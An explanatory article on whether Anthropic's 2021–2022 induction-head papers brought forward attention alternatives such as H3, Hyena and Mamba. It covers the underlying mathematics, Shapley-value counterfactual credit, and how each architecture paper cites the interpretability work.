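# Did Anthropic's induction-head research speed up alternatives to attention? The evidence on counterfactual impact

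## Induction heads, cheaper alternatives to attention, and what counterfactual impact means

Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described them in two papers, published in December 2021 and March 2022. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. The researchers gave safety as their motive, since people who understand how a model produces its outputs may be able to foresee and correct dangerous behaviour. Attention is the operation that makes transformer language models need so much computation for long texts. In the two years after the second paper, other researchers published H3, Hyena and Mamba, designs that replace all or most attention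 with operations that need less computation. All three papers cite the induction-head work.

A paper can cite Anthropic's research for a decisive idea or just for a convenient test, so citations alone don't show how much that research influenced these designs. If it influenced them a lot, then research meant to make AI safer also made AI more capable sooner than it would otherwise have been.

### Attention and its cost

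A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most of its successors, each token begins as a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers adds more vectors to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and each contains several heads that run in parallel.

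A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to $i$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's result is the average of the values under those weights:

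$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A final matrix, $W_O$, maps $r_i$ back into the residual stream. (Working implementations also divide each dot product by the square root of the key's dimension.) Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, while values and $W_O$ determine what it carries over. Elhage and colleagues analyse these as two separate circuits. An induction head has an unusual rule for where to read and a very simple rule for what to carry over.

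Long texts take a lot of computation because attention has so many weights $A_{ij}$. A text of $n$ tokens has about $n^2/2$ pairs of positions, which is half a million per head for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. This part of the computation therefore grows about a hundredfold when the text gets ten times longer.

Generating text adds a memory problem. A model writes one token at a time and compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing those tokens' keys and values at every step, the software stores them in the key-value cache. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) lists Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with 32 layers, 1,024 heads in all and 128 dimensions per head. Storing one key and one value per head takes 262,144 numbers per token, or half a megabyte at two bytes a number. A model of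 that shape with 100,000 tokens in its cache would need about 52 gigabytes for the cache, nearly four times what its weights occupy. Newer transformers shrink the cache by sharing keys and values among several heads, but it still grows with the length of the text.

### Three cheaper families

A sequence model is subquadratic if its computation grows more slowly than the square of the sequence length. Most such models belong to one of three families, which overlap considerably.

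A state-space model (SSM) carries a state of fixed size along the sequence and updates it linearly at each token:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the state, $x_t$ the input, $y_t$ the output, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned matrices. The state stays the same size however long the sequence gets, so every new token takes the same amount of computation to generate. If the matrices stay constant along the sequence, the recursion unrolls into $y_t = \sum_j C A^j B\, x_{t-j}$, a weighted sum of past inputs in which each weight depends only on how long ago the input came. This sum is a convolution, which hardware can compute for all positions at once during training. Mamba gives up the convolution so that the current token can determine how the state changes, which is called selection. Because the state has a fixed size, anything the model may need later has to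 fit into it. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared Mamba's states at matching positions of repeated sequences and found them very similar, which suggests that the states reflect the repetition. But Mamba needed longer contexts than a transformer before the effect appeared, because it builds up the pattern step by step, whereas attention can copy a token directly.

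Long convolutions drop the state and learn the weights of the sum themselves, in a filter $f$ as long as the input:

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t} f_j\, x_{t-j}$$

Computing this directly also takes quadratic time, but the fast Fourier transform reduces it to roughly $n \log n$. For 10,000 tokens, that is on the order of 130,000 steps, compared with attention's 50 million pairs, ignoring constant factors. However, $f_j$ depends on distance and not on content, so the token 40 places back gets the same weight whether or not it is relevant to the present one. Designers therefore add gating, which multiplies two signals element by element so that the content of one position can control what passes from another. Generation is also less efficient than training suggests, because the model has to keep its past inputs unless the filter can be converted back into a recursion.

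Linear attention stays closest to the original. It removes the softmax and passes keys and queries through some simple function $\phi$, after which past keys and values collapse into a single matrix:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad r_t = S_t\,\phi(q_t)$$

Multiplying this out gives $r_t$ as the sum of all past values $v_j$, each weighted by $\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_t)$, much as in ordinary attention (many versions also divide by the sum of the weights). The matrix $S_t$ stays the same size as the text gets longer. If the keys are all at right angles to one another and have length one, a query equal to one of them retrieves exactly the value stored under it. But in $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ vectors can be at right angles to one another, so once the text contains more than $d$ distinct keys, a query for one value starts to retrieve parts of others too.

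All three families therefore handle the gist of a long text with little compute, but they have trouble doing what an induction head does, which is to retrieve one particular item from far back in the text.

### The induction circuit

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, the sensible guess for the next token is B, because B followed the first A. To copy B, an attention head at position 4 should read from position 2. But an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and B's vector, as it enters the first layer, doesn't indicate that A came before it. A single ordinary attention layer therefore has no general way to find the right position.

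With two layers it works. In the first, a previous-token head reads, at every position, from the position just before it, and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at position 2 now encodes both that the token is B and that the token before it was A. In the second layer the induction head computes its keys from the copied part. Its query at position 4 encodes A and the key at position 2 encodes A as well, so their dot product is large and most of the attention weight goes to position 2. The value there still encodes B. The head writes it to position 4 and thereby raises the logit of B, the score from which the model computes B's probability. Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as a shift of the keys by one token. In simplified form the attention score is

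$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx x_i^\top W\, x_{j-1}$$

with a matrix $W$ that gives a large result when the two tokens are the same. The rule holds whatever A and B happen to be, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues checked this on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics of language are no help.

Models can also produce the same behaviour in other ways. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs in GPT-2 of a mechanism that copies the position of the earlier A and moves it forward by one. The paper defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated random sequence, because analysing the weights directly is much more complicated in large models with MLPs. Under this definition, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and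 raises that token's logit.

One of their experiments has a direct bearing on architecture. They trained transformers with "smeared" keys, in which a learned number $\alpha$ for each head (which the function $\sigma$ squeezes to between 0 and 1) mixes every key with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

This change builds the first half of the circuit into the model. With it, one-layer transformers got much better at using long contexts, which they otherwise never do, and deeper ones improved earlier in training. The change is in effect a short convolution over two tokens. Olsson and colleagues used it to test their hypothesis, not to propose a better model, but a reader who wanted recall that used less compute could have found a design hint in it. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) later found that a single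 layer of attention stalls on a test of looking up values by their keys, while single-layer Hyena and Mamba models can solve it, probably in part because they have short convolutions built in.

### What the two papers claimed, and how firmly

Elhage and colleagues published their paper on 22 December 2021 and made limited claims. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They wrote that in these toy models, induction heads explain in-context learning (the ability to use earlier text) and develop only in models with at least two attention layers. They added that large models also contain induction heads, and that this would be the subject of their next paper.

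In the next paper, published on 8 March 2022, Olsson and colleagues made the more ambitious proposal that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. This covered more than literal copying, since a head that matches similar rather than identical tokens could complete a pattern by analogy. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that pass the copying test and also attend to the right word when the model translates between English, French and German.

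They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss, or prediction error, between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Across 34 transformers, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there, at much the same level in large and small models. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token, on a geometric average, one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. The models' errors also changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two instances of "Mrs Dursley".

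Timing shows only correlation, so the team also removed heads one at a time and measured how much in-context learning was lost, a procedure called ablation. In small models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. The team ran no ablations on its full-scale models, where ablation takes much more compute.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, it rates the evidence "strong" for the first claim and "medium" for the second. For large models, it rates both "medium", and the evidence for the second is purely correlational. The abstract calls the evidence for the overall hypothesis "preliminary and indirect".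 The main rival explanation it considers is that large models form other kinds of cooperating heads at the same time as induction heads, and that these together account for more of the in-context learning.

Two outside researchers added replications to the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, replaced the attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealised ones. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the increase in loss from ablating the previous-token head, and a simple match-and-copy rule recovered about 65% for the induction head. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found probable induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

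Later work has cast doubt on the majority claim. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads in 12 models with function-vector heads, which compute a compact encoding of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The two kinds are similar enough to confound an ablation, so they removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) about as little as removing random heads did. But on the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split between few-shot learning and loss difference. However, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context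 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that without induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences, though that task is much closer to pattern copying than most few-shot tasks are. Yin and Steinhardt also observed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so the simpler induction mechanism may be a step towards the more powerful function-vector one.

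This dispute has limited bearing on the history of architectures. For someone designing a replacement for attention, it was enough that transformers reliably develop a circuit for exact recall over long distances and that the replacement might be unable to form one, even if induction heads do not explain most of in-context learning. The narrower claim that transformers develop this circuit is supported by causal evidence in small models, and the later ablations do not contradict it.

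### Three measures of influence

The crudest test of a contribution is whether a later result would ever have appeared without it. When several groups are working on the same problem, the result usually would have appeared eventually, so this test rarely separates large contributions from small ones.

Measuring impact in time is more informative. If a result appeared at date $T_{\text{with}}$ and would otherwise have appeared at $T_{\text{without}}$, the contribution brought it forward by $T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}$. For H3, Hyena and Mamba, this is how many months later they would have appeared without the induction-head research. The calculation is one case of a general formula for counterfactual impact, which Sempere (2019) gives in *Shapley values* as the value of the world minus the value of the world without the agent. Nobody can observe the second term, so it has to be estimated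 from indirect evidence.

The estimate also depends on how specifically one describes the result. Mamba exactly as published might never have existed if its developers had read different papers in 2022. But other people could have arrived at a subquadratic language model of about the same quality by other routes. This broader description is the one that matters for the pace of AI, and it gives a smaller speed-up.

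A paper may deserve credit for a new architecture even if its counterfactual impact is zero. Suppose two papers, P and Q, each contain the hint a designer needs, and either one alone would bring the architecture forward by 12 months. Having both brings no further gain. Without P, the designer would still get the hint from Q, so P's counterfactual impact is zero months, and the same is true of Q. But if neither paper existed, the architecture would have come a year later, so it seems wrong to conclude that neither contributed.

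The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which the contributors could have arrived. Let $v(S)$ be the months gained if only the contributors in the set $S$ exist. For $n$ contributors, the share of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(\text{those before } i \text{, plus } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\,\big]$$

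In the example, whichever of P and Q comes first adds 12 months, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each paper's share is $(12 + 0)/2 = 6$ months, and the shares add up to the 12 months actually gained. If a third paper would have served equally well, each share would fall to 4 months.

Plain counterfactuals can also overstate impact. If the designer had needed both P and Q, removing either would have lost the full 12 months, so the two impacts would add up to 24 months when the real gain was 12. *Shapley values*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this kind of double counting as a reason to use Shapley values when several parties contribute to one outcome. Each paper's share is again 6 months, so the Shapley value does not distinguish two papers that could have replaced each other from two that were both indispensable. That difference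 determines how much delay the loss of one paper would have caused.

Sempere prefers Shapley values wherever several contributors are involved, but the plain counterfactual is a better guide to a single decision when everyone else's choices are already fixed. If Q is already published, a laboratory that publishes P will not speed anything up, so it has no reason to count a Shapley share of 6 months against publication. If neither has been published, two laboratories can each assume that others will publish anyway and put their own effect at zero, yet together bring the architecture forward by a year.

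## What the architecture papers and their authors credit to the induction-head work

Fu, Dao and colleagues' *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which introduced H3, is dated 28 December 2022, almost ten months after the second induction-head paper. The team, mostly at Stanford, wanted to know why state-space models did well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on language. They cite both Anthropic papers in several places, for different purposes.

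### H3's credits, passage by passage

The H3 paper's introduction cites Olsson and colleagues for its method. Fu and colleagues test models on synthetic tasks, which are small artificial datasets that each require one particular skill. They write that earlier work had proposed such tasks as "a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers". When they describe their two tasks in detail, they add that Olsson and colleagues "argue" that the ability to solve variants of them accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning. That was the more ambitious of Anthropic's claims, and Olsson and colleagues had rated their own evidence for it as only medium in large models. Fu and colleagues leave out the ratings. The claim gave them a reason to expect that a test taking minutes on a tiny model would reveal something about large ones.

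The appendices give more credit. In the experimental details, Fu and colleagues describe their tasks as "inspired by" the work of Olsson and colleagues. In the related work section, they cite Elhage and colleagues for the idea that understanding the mechanisms inside large models may lead to better designs, and add that such explorations "informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages". This is the broadest credit in the paper, because it covers the layer as well as the tests. It is also vague, because it refers to "these and similar explorations" without connecting any of them to a particular part of the layer.

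In another appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how a transformer with two attention layers could solve the recall task. The sketch is the two-layer induction circuit, and they describe it as "inspired by the construction" in Olsson and colleagues' paper. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the risks of publishing interpretability research, quotes the sentence with that phrase as its evidence that interpretability inspired H3. But the sentence is about attention, which Fu and colleagues include for comparison, so the passage in the related-work section would have been better evidence.

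Other work gets at least as much credit. Fu and colleagues call the layer "loosely inspired by linear attention" and write that they took its multiplications from linear attention. For the associative recall task, they cite Ba and colleagues (2016), a paper on neural networks with rapidly changing weights. They thank Albert Gu, who led the work on S4, an influential earlier state-space model, for discussing the architecture with them. They also point out that Mehta and colleagues had already combined the Gated State Spaces (GSS) model with a few attention layers earlier in 2022.

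| Part of the H3 work | Source that Fu and colleagues name |
|---|---|
| Induction task | Olsson and colleagues |
| Associative recall task | Ba and colleagues, with Olsson and colleagues as inspiration for the tasks in general |
| Queries, keys, values and the multiplications between them | Linear attention |
| Long-term memory (the diagonal SSM) | Earlier state-space models by Gu and colleagues |
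| Memory of the preceding tokens (the shift SSM) | None |
| Two attention layers in the hybrid version | Precedent in Mehta and colleagues |

The shift SSM is the part that most resembles Anthropic's circuit, and it is the one for which the paper names no source.

### How an H3 layer recalls a value

Like attention, H3 multiplies its input by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. In the simplest case, where each head handles a single number per token, the layer computes

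$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The sign $\odot$ stands for gating. The shift SSM's state holds the last few inputs and moves each one down a place when a new token arrives. In its simplest setting, it outputs the previous token's key. The diagonal SSM carries information over the whole sequence and, in its simplest setting, adds up its inputs.

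In the paper's example of associative recall, the model reads the sequence a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a and should output 2, the value that followed the first a. Fu and colleagues prove that H3 can solve a small version of this task by giving every possible key its own head. The table shows the head for the key a. For readability, the value 2 is represented there as the number 2, while the proof uses a binary code.

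| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
| $K$: is this token a? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted $K$: was the previous token a? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted $K$ times $V$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum in the diagonal SSM | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
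| $Q$: is this token a? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At position 2 the shifted key is 1, so the first multiplication lets the value through to the diagonal SSM. The values 4, 3 and 1 follow other keys, and the zeros keep them out. The diagonal SSM then holds the 2 until the end. At position 9 the query is 1 again and the second multiplication releases it. (If the pair had occurred twice, the sum would be twice as large, and a later part of the model would have to correct for this.)

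Each step has a counterpart in the induction circuit. The shift SSM does the work of the previous-token head, because it brings the identity of the preceding token to the position of the token that followed it. The final multiplication by $Q$ does the work of the match in the induction head, and what it releases is the copied token. The correspondence becomes exact for heads with several dimensions. There, H3 multiplies every shifted key with every component of the value and adds the results to a matrix. If the shift is one token and the diagonal SSM is a plain sum, the layer computes

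$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,k_{t-1}^\top, \qquad r_t = S_t\,q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (k_{j-1}\cdot q_t)\,v_j$$

This is linear attention with the keys shifted by one token. The weight on the value at position $j$ depends on how well the current token matches the token at $j-1$, as in the induction circuit's score $x_i^\top W x_{j-1}$. H3 therefore does in one layer what ordinary attention needs two layers to do.

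H3 also differs from an induction head in two ways. An induction head can look back at all earlier tokens when it needs one, so nothing has to be selected in advance, whereas H3 has to write every pair into a fixed-size memory as it reads. H3 also adds up partial matches, while attention's softmax can put almost all the weight on one match. Fu and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because it uses only four keys and gives each its own head, but a language has far more possible keys than a layer has heads.

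### The shift and Anthropic's smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues had changed a transformer in nearly the same way in their smeared-key experiment, where every key was mixed with the one before it. H3's shift SSM produces a learned weighted sum of the last $m$ keys:

$$\bar{k}_t = c_0\,k_t + c_1\,k_{t-1} + \dots + c_{m-1}\,k_{t-m+1}$$

With $c_0 = \sigma(\alpha)$, $c_1 = 1-\sigma(\alpha)$ and all other weights at zero, this is the smeared key. In both designs, the change affects only the keys and lets one layer do what would otherwise take two. The designs otherwise differ, since Anthropic's model still used softmax attention.

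Fu and colleagues cite the paper that reports this experiment, but they don't mention smeared keys when they explain the shift or discuss related work. They motivate the shift with the tests, which showed that existing state-space models had trouble remembering which token came after a particular event. The new layer therefore needed a state that copies its input and passes it on. A shift matrix is an obvious way to build such a state for anyone who already works with state-space models.

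Fu and colleagues' sketch of the two-layer transformer connects the shift to Anthropic's work. They remark that the first layer's attention pattern approximates "the shift matrix", and refer back to their description of H3. So by the time they wrote the paper, they knew that the shift in their layer and the previous-token head in the induction circuit do the same thing. The remark doesn't show whether they designed the shift to imitate that head or noticed the similarity afterwards. Both are more plausible than direct copying from the smeared-key experiment, for which the only evidence is the resemblance.

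The resemblance did come up later. In June 2023, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, looked back at the designs that had led to Hyena. Two of H3's developers, Dan Fu and Christopher Ré, were among the authors. They write that earlier cheap forms of attention lacked a way to detect local changes in a sequence, and that RWKV, a recurrent language model, had supplied one by mixing each token with its predecessor before computing queries, keys and values. For the keys, in the post's notation,

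$$k_t = w_k\big(\mu_k\,u_t + (1-\mu_k)\,u_{t-1}\big)$$

where $u_t$ is the input and $w_k$ and $\mu_k$ are learned. This is the smeared-key formula again. Poli and colleagues note that a "similar idea" appeared in the "influential" induction-head paper, and write that RWKV's version lets the model implement induction heads.

They also claim that any long-sequence model without attention does worse at in-context learning if it lacks this mixing, though the post gives no measurements to support this. If they are right, the short convolution is one of the most valuable components in this family of models, and its origin matters. But the post presents Hyena's short filters as a generalisation of what RWKV did and cites Anthropic's experiment as a parallel, which is weaker than saying the designers got the idea from that experiment.

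### What the two tasks measured

In H3's induction task, the model reads a sequence of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. A special token appears at the end and once earlier, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a sequence of keys and values, 20 tokens long with a vocabulary of 10, and must output the value that belongs to the final key. Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on 5,000 examples of each task for 200 passes through the data and tested them on 500 new examples. They compared H3 and attention with GSS and S4D, a simplified version of S4.

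| Model | Induction task (accuracy in %) | Associative recall (accuracy in %) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The induction task separated the models much more sharply than the older task, associative recall. Both older models solved most cases of associative recall, but GSS, which its developers had built specifically for language, did hardly better than chance on the induction task. If Fu and colleagues had used only the older task in this form, they would still have found a gap, but it would have looked like a moderate weakness instead of a missing ability.

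However, H3's induction task, which takes its name from Anthropic's work, differs from what Olsson and colleagues measured. In their repeated random sequences, any token could be the one to match. In H3's task, the special token is the same in every example, so the model can learn during training to detect it and only has to store a single token. Associative recall, which comes from a 2016 paper, is closer to a real induction head in this respect, because the key at the end changes from one example to the next and the model can't determine in advance which pair it will need.

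Fu and colleagues took the failures as evidence of two missing abilities, remembering a token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. The shift and diagonal SSMs supply the first, and the multiplications supply the second. As they tell it, the tests came before the layer and determined its parts. Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford lab where Fu, Dao and Ré worked, gives the same order of events in a short March 2023 history of its long-sequence models. S4 was up to five points worse than transformers in perplexity, so the lab used "synthetic languages like associative recall" to find out which properties a language model needs, and this work led to H3. The lab also credits GSS with inspiring H3, but doesn't mention induction heads or Anthropic in the history.

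The two accounts therefore agree that recall tests shaped the layer, but they differ in whose work they mention. A popular summary leaves out many sources, so the omission of the induction-head papers is weak evidence against Anthropic's influence, but it does suggest that the lab did not see them as central to the layer's development.

### Hyena's operator and its acknowledgement

H3 still needed two attention layers to match transformers on language. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, set out to remove them. Their operator takes a value signal $v$ and several other projections of the input, $x^1$ to $x^N$, and alternates long convolutions with gating:

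$$z^1_t = v_t, \qquad z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t\,(h^n * z^n)_t, \qquad y_t = z^{N+1}_t$$

Here $h^n$ is a filter as long as the input and the star denotes convolution. With $N=2$ and filters that come from state-space models, this is H3, and with $N=1$ it is GSS. In Hyena a small neural network generates the filter weights from the position, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text. A decaying factor makes distant tokens count for less. Every projection first passes through a short convolution, usually over three tokens, whereas H3 mixed neighbouring tokens only in the keys.

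Interpretability is much more prominent in the Hyena paper than in the H3 paper. Poli and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues, along with H3, for growing evidence that attention uses only a small part of its quadratic capacity for language. On that basis, they question whether a good language model needs attention at all. They describe their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They used two-layer models for most tests because two is the usual number in circuit analysis, citing Elhage and colleagues. One figure shows Hyena's internal matrices on a string about the Dursley family, taken from *Causal scrubbing*, a study of induction heads.

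The influence on the design itself is harder to find. Poli and colleagues use the tests to derive three properties that a replacement for attention should have. What the layer does to its input should depend on that input, the number of parameters should not grow in proportion to the length of the text, and any token should be able to influence any later one. All three describe attention in general, and people knew them before anyone had described an induction head. The main tests are associative recall, majority voting, counting, learning a function from examples, and arithmetic. Only associative recall has much to do with induction, and Poli and colleagues justify it by pointing to its successful use in the design of H3.

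That test affected what they built. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, H3's accuracy fell from 92% to 10% when the vocabulary grew from 10 symbols to 40, while Hyena's fell from 100% to 85% and a transformer's from 100% to 82%. The models ranked in the same order on this test as on ordinary text after five billion training tokens, apart from a tie between Hyena and the transformer, so the researchers could compare designs in minutes instead of training a full language model for each. They used the test in particular to choose the filters. On sequences of 131,072 tokens with 30 symbols, Hyena's filters reached 97.2%, the next best kind 14.3%, and the state-space filters from H3 0.6%.

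(Such figures don't mean that Hyena is better at recall than attention. At 30,000 tokens a transformer managed only 32.4% against Hyena's 100%, but Poli and colleagues explain that they trained every model on just 2,000 examples, and that transformers can solve the task at greater lengths if they get enough examples and fit into memory.)

The best-known credit is in a blog post of 7 March 2023, also titled *Hyena Hierarchy*. There the developers write that their work "would not have been possible" without long-sequence models (S4, RWKV and H3), ways to parametrise long convolutions (S4 again, CKConv and SGConv), and "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", for which they cite Olsson and colleagues, Power and colleagues, and Nanda and colleagues. The same sentence appears on the website of the Ermon Group, the lab of co-author Stefano Ermon, but not in the April 2023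 version of the paper.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* attributes the sentence to the "Hyena paper" and shortens it to mention only the research on mechanistic understanding. The full sentence names eight works, including Olsson and colleagues'. Another of the eight, by Power and colleagues, isn't about language models. It describes grokking, where a small network trained on simple algorithmic data learns the general rule long after memorising its examples. The sentence reads more naturally as thanks than as a causal claim. Taken literally, it means that removing any one of the eight works would have prevented Hyena. Each would then deserve full credit for Hyena by a simple counterfactual measure, and an eighth of the credit by a Shapley calculation among them.

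Later in the blog post, the developers write, "We found our breakthrough by scaling down the problem", and they credit H3 with the groundwork for using synthetic tasks in this way. Three weeks later, Hazy Research's history attributed Hyena to "two simple insights". The first is that a state-space model amounts to a convolution as long as the input, so a more flexible convolution can replace it. The second is that H3's two gates can be extended to any number. The history traces the filters to earlier research on long convolutions and on neural networks that represent signals. Both insights start from H3 and don't depend on the induction-head papers. If those papers affected Hyena, they did so mainly through H3 and its tests.

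### Mamba's use of the induction task

Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba in December 2023. Gu had advised on H3 and Dao was one of its two lead authors, so both knew its tests well. Mamba cites Olsson and colleagues for the hypothesis that induction heads explain most of the in-context learning in large language models. It uses two artificial tasks to motivate selection: induction and selective copying. In selective copying, a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore irrelevant ones scattered between them. A convolution can't do this on its own, because its weights don't depend on the content of the input.

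Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on induction sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16. They describe this setup as comparable to the one used for H3, except that the sequences are longer. They then tested the models on sequences of 64 to 1,048,576 tokens. Mamba solved the task perfectly even at the longest length, about 4,000 times the training length. No other method, including H3 and Hyena, generalized beyond twice the training length.

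This is a striking result about generalisation, but it shows little about how much a model can remember. With 16 symbols, there are at most 16 facts of the form "this token was last followed by that one", however long the text is. The model has to learn to leave its state unchanged while irrelevant tokens go by, which selection allows. A long document contains far more facts that a reader might ask about.

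Anthropic's work supplied part of Mamba's argument for why selection matters, and a test that shows selection's advantage. Gu and Dao received the test in the form that H3's developers had given it. Mamba also builds on the H3 layer and keeps a short convolution, so any influence the induction-head papers had on H3 also reached Mamba indirectly.

### How far the credits can be trusted

Researchers may cite a work because it gave them an idea they would not otherwise have had, because it helps them explain an idea they found elsewhere or makes that idea seem more important, or because readers expect the citation. These citations look much the same in a paper. Authors also present their reasoning in an order that suits the reader, which may not be the order in which they developed it.

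Specific credits are more informative than general ones. It is believable that H3's developers took the induction task from Olsson and colleagues, because the task has Olsson and colleagues' name for the mechanism, the developers say so in several places in the paper, and they kept using such tests afterwards. The statement that interpretability "informed the design" is less informative, and the phrase "would not have been possible" is less informative still. The change in name from synthetic languages (Fu and colleagues) to "mechanistic design benchmarks" (Poli and colleagues) also looks partly like framing, because the central task was still associative recall and several of the added tasks had no connection with induction heads.

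A missing credit doesn't rule out influence either. Researchers forget where they first met an idea, and they can absorb one from a paper without noticing. The shift in H3 may owe something to the smeared keys, even though its developers never mention them. The acknowledgements don't suggest any personal contact with Anthropic. The H3 paper thanks only Gu for scientific discussion, and the Hyena paper thanks seven people for discussion and feedback, none of whom wrote the induction-head papers. Any influence most likely came from reading Anthropic's published work.

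None of the developers says in these papers and posts what they would have done without the induction-head work, which would be the most direct evidence of its counterfactual impact. The closest evidence is Hazy Research's history, in which associative recall alone is enough to explain how the lab arrived at H3. That task had been available for six years, but its age doesn't explain why state-space researchers began designing layers around it in 2022. The only reason Fu and colleagues give for choosing such tasks is Olsson and colleagues' claim that these tasks account for most in-context learning. The most credible contribution of the induction-head papers to H3 is therefore that they persuaded its developers to take a simple recall test seriously, probably sooner than they otherwise would have.

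## State-space models and their ingredients before the induction-head papers

Publication dates can check these credits without depending on what researchers remember or choose to acknowledge. The two induction-head papers came out in December 2021 and March 2022, so they can't have influenced work published earlier. Much of what went into H3 is older than both papers. Three of H3's six authors worked on the mathematics behind its long-term memory in 2020.

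### From HiPPO to S4

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and, like a state-space model, keeps a state of fixed size. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, treated this as a problem of approximation. They regarded the input so far as a curve $f$ and looked for the polynomial with $N$ coefficients that fits it best. Those coefficients, $c$, are the state. The best fit changes as new input arrives, and they showed that it follows a linear differential equation:

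$$\frac{d}{dt}c(t) = A(t)\,c(t) + B(t)\,f(t)$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are derived from a choice about how to weight the past. One choice gives equal weight to everything in a recent window, and another gives equal weight to the whole history. A good memory can therefore be calculated, whereas earlier recurrent networks had to learn one by trial and error. The main tests, none of which involved language modelling, were recognising handwritten digits from pixels in scrambled order, classifying the paths of moving objects, and reconstructing a signal over millions of steps.

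*Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, October 2021) turned this equation into a trainable layer that can run as either a recurrence or a convolution. Four of H3's six authors worked on that paper. The layer did well on images, speech and medical sensor readings, but the main tests again included no language modelling. The HiPPO matrix was essential to the layer's success. Using it in place of a random matrix raised accuracy on a digit-recognition test from 60% to 98%.

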